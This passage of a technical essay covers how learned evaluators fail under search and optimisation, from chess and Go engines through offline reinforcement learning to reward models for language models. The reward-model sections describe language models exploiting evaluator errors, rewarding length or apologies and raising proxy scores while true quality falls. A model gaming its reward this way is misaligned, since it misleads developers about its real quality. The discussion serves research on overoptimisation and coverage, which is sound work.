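Search also has to score moves that no sensible player would make, and lines containing them soon make up most of the tree. Suppose each side always has 30 legal moves, three of them sensible. Of the 900 possible two-move lines, nine (1%) contain only sensible moves. Of the 810,000 four-move lines, 81 (0.01%) do. Alpha-beta skips many of these lines, but not all.

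How accurately a program values the positions it searches affects how well it learns. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, started some of an AlphaZero-style program's training games from positions in its search trees. In Connect Four, its squared error was 33% lower than the standard program's on searched positions (0.108 against 0.161) and 23% lower on positions from ordinary games. It won 63% of its games against the standard program. Broader coverage may not be the only reason, because the training games were also shorter and gave more than twice as many separate results to learn from.

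MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, plans with a learned model instead of the rules, so its search can continue past the end of a game into states that cannot exist. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) found that in Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, larger searches contained a larger share of these states. MuZero still played well, so unfamiliar positions in the tree do not always lead to bad moves.

In some artificial games, deeper search makes play worse. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, produced this effect with an evaluator that recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, and eliminated it with one that recognised wins at various levels. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), earlier research found the effect strongest where there are many moves, neighbouring positions have unrelated values and the evaluator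 gives only a few distinct scores. The effect occurs in parts of chess but is not widespread in real games.

### Choosing the highest score

Suppose an engine is choosing among 30 equally good moves, and the evaluator's score for each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The engine picks the move with the highest score. The largest of 30 normal draws is on average 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, so the evaluator overrates the chosen move by about 0.20 on average, even though it has no bias on any single move.

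This mistake is harmless while all the moves are equally good. Now let three of the moves lead to unfamiliar positions, where the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5:

| Case | Engine picks an unfamiliar move | Average overrating of the chosen move | Average loss in true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same errors for all 30 moves | 10% | 0.20 | 0 |
| Larger errors for the three unfamiliar moves | 72% | 0.48 | 0 |
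| Larger errors, and the three moves are worse by 0.3 | 41% | 0.44 | 0.12 |

The evaluator is unbiased on every move and underrates as many unfamiliar moves as it overrates. The engine still favours unfamiliar moves, but only because their scores vary more.

Errors that all the moves share don't affect which move is chosen. If the evaluator overrates every move by 0.3, the ranking stays the same. Neighbouring positions in a game have much in common, so their errors are often similar. The example assumes independent errors, so it probably exaggerates the problem for familiar positions.

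Taking the opponent's replies into account biases the score downwards. If each of the 30 moves has 30 equally good replies, and the errors are in the scores after those replies, minimax uses the reply with the lowest score for the engine. The final score is then too low by about 0.12 on average, instead of too high by 0.20.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which action to take in each state. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns from a fixed record of somebody else's actions and cannot try any of its own. Many methods train a network Q(s, a) to estimate the total future reward after action a in state s. The Bellman update gives the network this target:

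target for Q(s, a) = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward, s′ the next state and γ the discount, as in value iteration. The recorded data supply s, a, r and s′. But the maximum is taken over every action in s′, and the network extrapolates the values of actions that nobody tried there.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and, in some state, the recorded action earns 1 and ends the episode, but the network gives a value of 5 to an untried action that is really worth nothing. If earlier rewards are zero, the values of the three preceding states, working backwards, become 4.5, 4.05 and 3.6 instead of 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. The network can match every target exactly and still have the wrong values for all these states, even if the dataset contains them many times with correct rewards.

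The error can also compound. Suppose an action earns 1 and leads back to the same state, so that its correct value is 10 with a discount factor of 0.9. If the network always rates some untried action 5% higher than the recorded one, the recorded action's value must satisfy Q = 1 + 0.9 × 1.05 × Q, which gives about 18. If it rates the untried action 12% higher, the multiplier on Q exceeds 1 and the value grows without limit.

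Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) call this extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. They trained a standard method, DDPG, on three datasets from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The first contained a million varied steps from another DDPG agent's whole training run, with a lot of random noise added to its actions. The second contained a million steps by an expert. The third was collected while two agents learned from it side by side, with only one of them choosing the actions.

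In all three cases, the agent that could not act did worse than the one that collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. With the expert's data, it soon learned to prefer actions the expert had not taken. An agent that can act would try an overrated action, get a poor reward and correct its estimate.

The side-by-side experiment shows that coverage depends on the learner as well as the data. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a repeat of it on 57 Atari games. The two networks gave similar values to the actions the active agent usually took, but agreed less about other actions. After 100 million steps, they preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. A dataset that recorded one agent's mistakes was enough for that agent, but not for one that made different mistakes.

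Fujimoto and colleagues also tested two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm. In both, 5,000 random steps covered enough for DDPG to learn successfully. For larger tasks, they restricted the choice of action. Their method trains a second network to generate actions like those in the data, adjusts them slightly and picks the one with the highest value. In every task, it matched or beat the policy that collected the data. When they allowed larger adjustments on the expert data, performance dropped and the values became less stable.

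### Lowering the values of unseen actions

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changed the values instead of restricting the actions. Their method, CQL, adds a penalty to the training loss:

α · (average Q over the policy's actions − average Q over the recorded actions)

If a table stored each value separately, the update would become

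Q_new = target − α · (π/β − 1)

where π is the probability that the learned policy takes the action and β is the action's share of the data in that state. With α = 1, an action that the policy takes half the time but that makes up 5% of the data loses 9 points. One that the policy takes half the time and that makes up 95% gains about 0.5. The fewer examples there are, the larger the penalty for relying on them.

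Kumar and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the policy's estimated value is at most its true value, with high probability. The proofs cover tables, linear functions and some networks, but not deep networks in general. They therefore also measured the estimated value minus the true value on three Hopper datasets:

| Policies that produced the data | CQL | Lowest of 2 networks | Lowest of 20 networks | BEAR |
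|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and expert | −43 | 3.7 million | 24,050 | 66 |
| Mixed | −11 | 15 million | 2,470 | 1,399 |
| Medium | −7 | 26 trillion | 885,000 | 4 |

BEAR is an earlier method that keeps the policy close to the data. Taking the lowest value estimate from several networks is a common way to reduce overestimation, but it failed badly here, even with 20 networks. The networks probably made similar errors on the same unseen actions.

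Lower values also led to better actions. On a mixture of random and expert data for a simulated walker, CQL scored 91.1 and the best earlier method in the comparison scored 2.7, on a scale where 100 is about expert level. With only random data for Hopper, CQL scored 10.8 and an earlier method scored 12.0, so the penalty did not make up for the lack of good behaviour in the data.

The penalty in conservative Q-learning (CQL) can be too strong. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that CQL did worse as the share of random data in mixed datasets rose. A lower bound on an action's value can also be far below the true value if the action is good but nobody tried it. Similarly, a chess engine might reject a winning queen sacrifice because its data contain none like it.

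### A measure of coverage

The concentrability coefficient measures how well a dataset covers a policy. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) defines it as

C = max over s and a of d(s, a) / μ(s, a)

where d(s, a) is the share of the policy's steps that take action a in state s, and μ(s, a) is that pair's share of the data. If C is 1, the shares match exactly. If the policy ever uses a pair that is missing from the data, C is infinite.

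The same ratio works for kinds of position. With p(r) for a kind's share in training, q(r) for its share in use and e(r) for its average error, no ratio q(r)/p(r) exceeds C, so

error in use = Σ q(r) e(r) ≤ C × Σ p(r) e(r) = C × error in training

In the opening section's example, a kind of position made up 0.1% of the data and 20% of use, so C is 200. The training error was about 0.02, so the bound is about 4, which is useless because no error can exceed 1. The actual error in use was 0.096. A small C guarantees a small error in use, but a large C doesn't mean the error will be large.

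For offline learning, the coefficient that matters is the one for the best policy. When this is finite, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a number of samples of order

S · H² · C / ε²

is enough to find a policy within ε of the best, where S is the number of states and H the number of steps. Doubling C doubles the data required. The data need not cover bad policies, so a program can learn good play without examples of every blunder, provided it avoids relying on values it has no data for. When C is infinite, no method can guarantee better results than the policy that collected the data.

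*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that nobody can calculate this coefficient from the data alone, because it depends on the best policy, which is unknown. The coefficient also counts each state separately. Almost every middlegame position in chess is new, so C would be infinite for practically any dataset, yet engines evaluate most new positions well. To apply the idea to a neural network, a developer has to decide which positions count as the same kind, because the mathematics doesn't determine this.

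### Reward models

A reward model is a learned evaluator that scores a language model's answers. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers, each labelled with the one people preferred. They then use its scores either in best-of-n, where the language model writes n answers and the program returns the one with the highest score, or in reinforcement learning, where the scores serve as rewards for further training the language model.

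Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far optimisation against a learned reward model can go before it does harm. Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as true. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of its comparisons and used them to select answers. As selection became stronger, the true score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score continued to rise.

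They measured the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(new probability / original probability) over the answers that the new policy gives. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 10 for n = 60,000. With d as its square root, these formulas fitted the true score:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β), so halving β doubles that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

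Selecting on ordinary noise cannot explain the fall. If an answer's score is its true quality plus independent normal noise of equal variance, each extra point of score still means half a point more quality on average. As with the 30 chess moves, quality rises less than the score, but it doesn't fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the reward model's training distribution. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. The researchers did not test this explanation directly, and noise with occasional very large errors could also cause a fall.

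Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, connect the fall to coverage. For one prompt, let ε² be the reward model's average squared error over the language model's ordinary answers. Leaving out logarithms and constants, their bound on how far best-of-n falls short of a good policy is

C/n + √(n · ε²)

C is a coverage coefficient like the one above, except that it uses the average ratio of probabilities instead of the largest. As n grows, the C/n term shrinks because the draws are more likely to include a good answer, but the other term grows because they are also more likely to include one that the reward model overrates.

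Suppose a model produces a worthless answer with probability 1 in 1,000, and the reward model gives that answer the top score but scores every other answer correctly. Suppose also that no other answer ties with it. If scores run from 0 to 1, the reward model's average squared error is at most 0.001. A single draw returns the worthless answer 0.1% of the time. Choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 draws returns it 63% of the time, and choosing from 10,000 returns it almost always.

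Huang and colleagues propose a method that limits how much selection can raise any answer's probability. If the limit is a factor of ten, the program returns the bad answer at most 1% of the time, however many answers it draws. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the new method's accuracy rose and then stayed roughly level. Like CQL, the method loses some good but rare answers in exchange for this protection.

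### Reward models in 2026

More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a reward model of 70 billion parameters as the standard and smaller ones trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a factor of 500, raises √(log M) by only 40%. For the smallest reward model, log M without the square root fitted almost equally well, so the slowness of the growth is better established than its exact form. Aouad and colleagues derive the law from a model in which each answer's quality is an independent normal draw, much like the errors in the chess example.

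Quality can also rise and then fall with newer kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained language models on scores from written checklists and tested them on different medical questions. A separate measure of quality peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while the training score climbed to 72%. On science questions, quality fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

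Sometimes researchers can identify the feature that misled the reward model. For example, the reward model in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. In robotics, *CriticHack* (2026) found that a visual reward model's evaluation hid errors on the subset of cases that optimisation amplified, as average error can.

Optimisation can also reduce coverage when the rewards are exactly right. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a case in which a language model initially gives the second-best answer twice as often as the best. Reinforcement learning moves probability away from worthless answers, mostly to the second-best one. Meanwhile, the average reward rises, but the probability of the best answer falls to the order of e^(−1/(4√ε)), where ε is the target accuracy. For ε = 0.0001,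 that is about one in 70 billion. If developers collected new comparisons from the model at that point, the best answer would almost never appear in them. The proof covers only this constructed case, so it does not establish how often this happens in practice.

### How far the comparison with games goes

In both fields, a program picks the highest-scoring of many candidates, and the evaluator's errors are likely to be largest where it had little data. The closest match to a game engine is a program that builds a mathematical solution step by step and uses a learned verifier to choose which partial solutions to continue. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared this method with writing many complete solutions and checking whether any was correct. Guided search did better with few samples, by over 20% in one case, but fell behind as the number of samples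 grew. It did worse still on problems unlike the verifier's training data.

More search does not always have this effect. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025), a language model wrote many solutions, compared them and checked its own work, and results kept improving with more computation. Comparing two solutions can help locate an error that a single score would miss.

A game engine has two protections against evaluator errors that systems using a reward model usually lack. Its search can reach checkmate or another final result, which can be scored from the rules without an evaluator. Tests or a proof checker can provide a similar check on generated code or formal proofs, but essays have no equivalent. The engine's opponent also looks for replies that refute an overrated move, whereas best-of-n sampling selects the highest-scoring answer without looking for flaws in it.

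Reinforcement learning also optimises against the evaluator for much longer than a search does. An engine searches for one move, plays it and starts again from a new position. A language model in training changes its parameters over thousands of updates, so it can learn a habit that earns high scores on almost every prompt. In this respect it is more like the opponent trained against KataGo than KataGo's own search.

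## Adding missing data and recognising unfamiliar positions

A developer can add positions of a missing kind to the training data, or have the program recognise such positions when it meets them and treat the evaluator's values for them with caution. Adding data works only for kinds of position that the developer or some automatic method finds.

### Auditing the data

A coverage audit begins by dividing positions into groups, for example by material difference, by where the kings stand or by how many pieces remain. The developer counts each group in the training data, and again among the positions that the engine evaluates during its searches. The developer then takes a random sample from each group and compares the evaluator's values with more reliable ones. Invented figures for a chess evaluator, with errors on a scale from 0 to 1, show how to read the result:

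| Material lead | Share of training data | Share of search tree | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 pawns | 90% | 55% | 0.03 |
| 3 to 9 pawns | 9.9% | 30% | 0.05 |
| More than 9 pawns | 0.1% | 15% | 0.30 |

Positions with a lead of more than nine pawns account for 1% of the average error on the training data but 59% of the average error in the search. If the error on these positions were 0.04 instead of 0.30, they would be just as rare but hardly worth adding. Counting positions is therefore a way to choose which kinds to test, and the measured error on those kinds shows whether the gap does any harm.

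Grouping positions by a single feature can hide a gap. The data may contain many positions with a king in the middle of the board and many with queens, but hardly any with both, so combinations are worth counting too. The side to move also matters, as Michel found with GNU Backgammon's training set.

Small samples can miss a serious problem. If the evaluator is badly wrong on 1% of the positions in a group, about one in twenty samples of 300 positions will contain no such error.

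Endgame tables give exact values when few pieces remain. With more pieces, the usual substitute is a deep search, but in a fortress it can repeat the evaluator's mistake, so the audit misses it. Playing the position out or evaluating it with a different engine gives a more independent check.

An audit also covers only the groups that somebody thought to define. Sorting KataGo's training positions by move number and number of stones would probably not have revealed the problem with rings, because every group would have mixed a few positions containing rings with thousands of ordinary ones.

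### Starting games from an archive

Grupen and colleagues removed the worst errors from their tic-tac-toe program by starting its games from random legal positions. But in a large game, most random positions have little in common with those a search reaches. Trudeau and Bowling's Go-Exploit instead keeps an archive of positions from the program's own experience. It starts some training games from positions drawn at random from this archive and the rest from the normal starting position.

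The archive holds positions either from earlier training games or from the search trees behind those games. For chess, the search trees look like the better source, since they include positions where a player has lost a queen, which players avoid in the games. A program that started games from those positions would get real results for them, and its training positions would be more like the ones it has to evaluate.

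Trudeau and Bowling tested four versions of the archive in Go on a 9×9 board. On positions from search trees, the average squared error was 0.244 for the standard program and between 0.165 and 0.179 for programs using the archives. These errors are relative to the results of the program's own play, not to perfect play. The programs with archives won 75–80% of their games against the standard program after 300 training steps, but 64–67% after 900. By then, archives of searched positions were no better than archives of game positions.

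KataGo varies its starting positions differently, by sampling the opening moves from its policy head and sometimes branching off from an earlier game with a different move. When Trudeau and Bowling added these two techniques to a standard AlphaZero program for Connect Four, it learned slightly faster, but not as fast as with Go-Exploit.

Go-Exploit's main drawback is that its archives of searched positions need extra processes that play complete games just to fill them. It may also mainly speed up learning, since with other settings the standard program reached the same win rate in Connect Four, but more slowly.

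Shuffling the starting position is a simpler way to add missing data. Chess960 has 960 starting arrangements, and giving each side its own arrangement makes 921,600 combinations. Kings and rooks then start on unusual squares, which adds some piece placements that the data lacked. But both sides still begin with a full set of pieces, so positions with lopsided material should stay about as rare as before. Part of the data also goes to arrangements that ordinary chess never produces.

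### Seeking out misjudged positions

Leela's odds bots use the search from *Search-contempt*, which freezes the simulated opponent's move frequencies after N visits. If a reply received n of those N visits, the search chooses it with probability n/N from then on, however good or bad it turns out to be. The search for the side to move continues as usual.

Suppose that White is considering a pawn move, and that Black's three replies have received 3, 1 and 1 of the first five visits. Further search shows that the replies are worth +0.3, +0.1 and −0.9 to White. An ordinary search concentrates on the reply worth −0.9 and rejects the pawn move. With the frequencies frozen, the pawn move keeps an average value of

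0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = +0.02

so White plays it if everything else is worth 0. Black then runs a full search, finds the strong reply and usually wins. The training data now contain a position that the network thought was level, with a loss for White as its label.

*Search-contempt* gives an example from a chess game. White could have kept the balance with a rook move but advanced a pawn instead. The network valued the new position at 0.004 for White, although the correct value was about −0.82. After Black's reply, the network's value was −0.34.

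Training games need variety, and AlphaZero gets it by sometimes choosing weaker moves at random. The paper compared search-contempt with this random method, using settings that gave both the same ratio of decisive games to draws in self-play. With N = 5 and 1,000 visits per move, search-contempt won 37 games against the random method, drew 46 and lost 17. That is an advantage of 70 Elo, although with 100 games the true figure could plausibly be from 20 to 120. Search-contempt therefore seems to produce variety with less damage to the quality of play. However, it needs more computation, because the two players can't share a search tree and the program has to clear the tree after every move.

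The paper proposes a training schedule but reports no network trained with it, so the effect on evaluation errors is unknown. The method is also limited to positions that a five-visit search gets wrong and a 1,000-visit search gets right, so it would do little for errors like KataGo's on rings, which can persist through a very long search.

### Random inputs in poker

Broad data can be enough without any search for errors. In *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2019), Kovařík, Seitz and colleagues trained value networks for three games with hidden information: Leduc hold'em (a small version of poker) and the bidding games goofspiel and oshi-zumo. The value of a situation in these games depends on what each player might be hiding, so the network's input includes the probability of each hidden possibility as well as everything both players can see.

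To make training data, the researchers gave both players random strategies for the first part of the game, solved the rest, and used the resulting values as labels. They used the trained network in a search for good strategies. Sensible players don't act at random, so the search evaluated probabilities very different from those in the training data. The network's errors on these inputs were still close to its errors on the training distribution. On a normalised scale, an ideal opponent could gain less than 0.01 against the resulting strategies, compared with 0.2 to 0.7 when a constant replaced the network.

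Kovařík and colleagues also created coverage gaps deliberately. They left out one public state at a time (a public state is everything both players can see), trained on the others, and tested on the missing one:

| Game | Public states | Worst error on a missing state |
|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel | 9 | 2.6 |
| Oshi-zumo | 17 | 0.1 |
| Leduc hold'em | 87 | 0.08 |

With nothing left out of the training data, the worst errors were about 0.1 or less. The networks could therefore make up for missing data in two of the games but not in goofspiel, where each public state was a ninth of the data and the other eight offered less to generalise from. A developer could add this test to a coverage audit, but would have to train a new network for every group left out.

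*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) used a larger game, a version of Texas hold'em in which the players start betting once four shared cards are face up. A network trained on random probabilities learned nothing useful, whereas one trained through self-play supported strong play.

The number of inputs probably explains much of the difference. In Leduc hold'em, each player could hold any of three cards in a given public state, so the network receives six probabilities. In Texas hold'em with four shared cards, each player could hold any of 1,128 pairs, so the network receives 2,256. Random samples can cover a six-dimensional space fairly well, but they cover very little of a space with over two thousand dimensions. Chess, with 768 inputs in the basic encoding, is more like Texas hold'em in this respect.

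### A head that predicts errors

Go-Exploit chooses from its archive at random, so as the program improves, more of its games start from positions it already judges well. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, add a head to the network that looks for positions the program judges badly. They measure this by a position's regret, which is the average squared difference between the search's values and the final result, from that position to the end of the game. In this invented game, White loses, so the result is −1:

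| Position | Search value for White | Squared difference | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.21 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 3.24 | 1.86 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 3.24 | 1.52 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 2.56 | 0.94 |
| 5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 6 | −0.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Position 2 has the highest regret because the program becomes badly overconfident there and stays so for two more moves. The program uses regret as follows:

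1. After each game, the new head ranks all the positions from the game and its search trees, and the program takes the top one.
2. If this position occurred in the game, the program calculates its regret from the result. If it occurred only in a search tree, another head estimates the regret.
3. The position goes into a buffer of 100. If the buffer is full, it replaces the position with the lowest regret, provided that its own is higher.
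4. Half of all new games start from the buffer. The program picks each position with a probability proportional to its regret to the tenth power.
5. After such a game, the program replaces the position's stored regret with the average of the old figure and the new one.

A position with twice the regret of another is therefore 1,024 times as likely to start a game. If position 2 enters the buffer with a regret of 1.86 and the next game from it gives a regret of 0.2, its stored regret falls to 1.03 and its weight drops by a factor of about 370.

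The head in step 1 predicts a ranking because regret itself is hard to predict. Most positions have a regret near zero, and the large values shrink once the program has practised those positions. If ρ(s) is the softmax of the head's scores and R(s) is the regret, training minimises

−log Σ ρ(s) e^(R(s))

This loss is lowest when the position with the most regret has the highest score. In tests, this head chose positions with higher true regret than those chosen by a head that predicted regret directly.

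The finished programs were stronger than both alternatives:

| Game | Advantage over AlphaZero | Advantage over Go-Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 9×9 Go | 76 Elo | 96 Elo |
| 10×10 Othello | 70 Elo | 50 Elo |
| 11×11 Hex | 84 Elo | 122 Elo |

The table also implies that Go-Exploit finished behind AlphaZero in Go and Hex, although it had been ahead early in training. Tsai and colleagues ran each experiment only twice, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

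They also continued training a strong 9×9 Go network that won 69.3% of its games against a KataGo network of the same size. After about 100 more GPU-hours, the regret method raised this to 78.2%. AlphaZero reached 70.2% and Go-Exploit reached 69.2%, and neither change was meaningful. The extra heads made each round of training 25% slower for a small network but only about 3% slower for this larger one.

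While positions were in the buffer, their average regret fell from 0.655 to 0.296 in Go, from 0.828 to 0.638 in Othello and from 0.848 to 0.657 in Hex. These figures probably overstate how much the program learned about the positions. A position can enter the buffer after one unlucky game, and its regret would then tend to fall anyway. It leaves when its regret is the lowest in the buffer.

A similar head could flag values with a large predicted error during play. It would be least reliable inside a coverage gap, because it learns only from errors on training positions. For the earlier one-input evaluator, x − c · max(0, x − 4), such a head could predict zero error everywhere, including at +9, where the evaluator is wrong by 10 if c = 2. Rings cause the same problem. If neither side attacks a doomed ring in a self-play game, the game ends as the evaluator predicted, so the measured error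 is small.

KataGo has outputs of this kind, which predict how far its current estimates will be from its estimates a few moves later. Its search gives less weight to evaluations with a large predicted error. This may help in unsettled fights, but it is doubtful whether it protects against unfamiliar positions. In many of KataGo's losses to the trained opponent, its estimate of its winning chances hardly changed until the end, so there was little short-term change to predict.

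### Ensembles that agree on a wrong value

An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately, usually from different initial weights. The program uses the average of their outputs as the value and the spread as a warning. Suppose five copies of the one-input evaluator end up with c equal to 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. They give the same value as each other on every training position, but at +9 they return 9, 6.5, 4, 1.5 and −1. The average is 4 and the standard deviation is 3.5, a clear sign that the training data do not determine the answer.

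The warning depends on the networks extrapolating differently. If weight decay had pulled every c to zero, all five would return 9. If they all used clipped units that level off at +3, all five would return 3. The spread would be zero in both cases, even though at least one of the two answers must be wrong.

Networks sometimes share a mistake, as Grupen and colleagues' three networks did in 4×4 tic-tac-toe. The four Go programs all misjudged rings, although they came from separate projects and so should have differed more than copies of one network with different initial weights. Ensembles generally did best in Ovadia and colleagues' tests, but agreement between networks doesn't prove that a value is correct.

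An ensemble of five also needs about five times as much computation for each evaluation. Even a 2.5% slowdown is a serious drawback in a chess engine, so the ensemble could be practical there only for a few positions, such as those at the end of the line the engine expects.

### Measuring distance from the training data

A program can also compare a position directly with its training data. A distance method finds the nearest training example and gives a warning if that example is too far away, while a density method estimates how probable the position is under the training distribution. Both methods need a measure of similarity, and the obvious measure works badly for board games.

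In the basic NNUE encoding, removing White's queen from the starting position changes one input, so the new board is at distance 1 from the starting position. If each side moves five different pieces without captures, 20 inputs change and the distance is √20, or about 4.5. By this measure, the board with the missing queen looks much more familiar than an ordinary opening. Similarly, in Go, a single stone can turn an ordinary group into a ring.

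Distances between the network's internal values may be more useful. In Wang and colleagues' pair of boards, some of KataGo's internal values changed sharply when a stone closed the ring, so a detector might be able to use that change. But if whatever makes a position unusual barely affects the network's internal values, they will look ordinary.

Density estimates give almost every middlegame position a tiny probability, so a low probability alone is not a useful warning. A cruder method uses the counts from an audit to flag any position whose group has, say, fewer than 10,000 training examples. This takes almost no time, but it detects only gaps the developer has already identified. The material threshold for Stockfish's small network was roughly this kind of rule.

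### Limits on any detector

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* when a program that has seen only familiar inputs can learn to recognise unfamiliar ones. They looked for methods whose error approaches the lowest achievable as the data grow, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs they considered.

If familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, no method of telling them apart succeeds in general, because the better label for an input that could be either depends on how often each kind occurs in use, and the training data don't contain that information. Even without overlap, detectors built from standard fully connected networks can succeed in general only if the number of possible inputs is finite. In that case, a program can in principle collect practically every familiar input and reject everything else.

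This theorem doesn't rule out a detector for chess, because chess has a finite number of positions. But that finiteness offers little practical help, since a program that accepted only positions it had already seen would reject almost every middlegame.

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the analysis to detectors that only have to rank inputs by familiarity, without setting a cutoff. They measured the chance that a random familiar input ranks above a random unfamiliar one, and found similar limits even on this seemingly easier task.

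Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened one of the limits. They proved that a program cannot always learn to detect unfamiliar inputs, even if they don't overlap with familiar ones and the program can use any kind of rule and collect any number of examples before it stops.

Additional assumptions make detection possible. If every unfamiliar input is more than a distance τ from every familiar one, a program can accept anything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it accepts more of the familiar ones as the data grow. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size, a designer can know in advance how many examples will be enough. Garov and Chaudhuri obtain similar results when one of the two distributions is sufficiently smooth.

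These results help explain why detectors can do well on image tests and still fail on games. Photographs of house numbers may be far enough from photographs of animals, by some useful measure, to meet the minimum distance requirement. In Go, a closed ring differs from an open one by a single stone, so the program would need a measure by which that stone makes a large difference. Fang and colleagues conclude that no single detector will work everywhere.

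### Corrections learned during the search

Stockfish can adjust the value of an unfamiliar position without recognising that it is unfamiliar. Its correction history records how far search results have differed from the evaluator's scores in positions that share a feature, such as the same pawn structure, and the engine uses this record to correct the scores of later positions with that feature. If searches keep returning scores about a pawn lower than the evaluator's, the engine starts to lower its scores for similar positions.

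Correction history can help with an unfamiliar position if the search finds something that contradicts the evaluator, such as a stalemate or a forced repetition. In a fortress where every line ends at +7, the search result equals the evaluator's score, so there is nothing to correct. Stockfish's announcement of version 18 says that correction history and other changes to the search made the engine significantly better at detecting stalemates and evaluating fortresses. It reports no separate test of correction history, so its share of the improvement is unknown.

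### Responding to a warning

The simplest response to a warning is to search deeper. In the pawn-move example from *Search-contempt*, the network's value fell from 0.004 to −0.34 after a single reply, so a short search would have revealed much of the danger. Deeper search helped KataGo far less in positions with rings of stones.

The program can also switch to another evaluator. A plain piece count may be safer than a network when one side has three extra queens, but it would still score a fortress as winning. The two evaluators' scores need a common scale, or the program may make mistakes at the boundary between them, as GNU Backgammon did.

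Moving doubtful scores towards zero can cause blunders. Suppose an engine is losing and can choose between a familiar position scored at −5 and an unfamiliar one scored at −9. If it halves doubtful scores, the unfamiliar position becomes −4.5 and the engine chooses it. Subtracting a penalty from doubtful scores avoids this, because it makes unfamiliar positions less attractive whether the engine is winning or losing. As with conservative Q-learning, the drawback is that the engine will sometimes reject a good sacrifice.

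An engine must play a move, but an analysis program can decline to give a value, and a system that uses a reward model can send a doubtful answer to a person. Whether this is practical depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. If a detector flags 90% of a missing kind of position and 5% of all others, and the missing kind makes up 0.1% of the positions evaluated, fewer than 2% of the warnings are correct, and users may learn to ignore them. If the missing kind makes up 20%, as in the opening section's example, 82% of the warnings are correct. Declining to evaluate the flagged positions would then reduce the average error from 0.096 over all positions to about 0.03 over the rest. That figure assumes the missing positions arise by chance, whereas an opponent who could test the detector would aim for the 10% it fails to flag.
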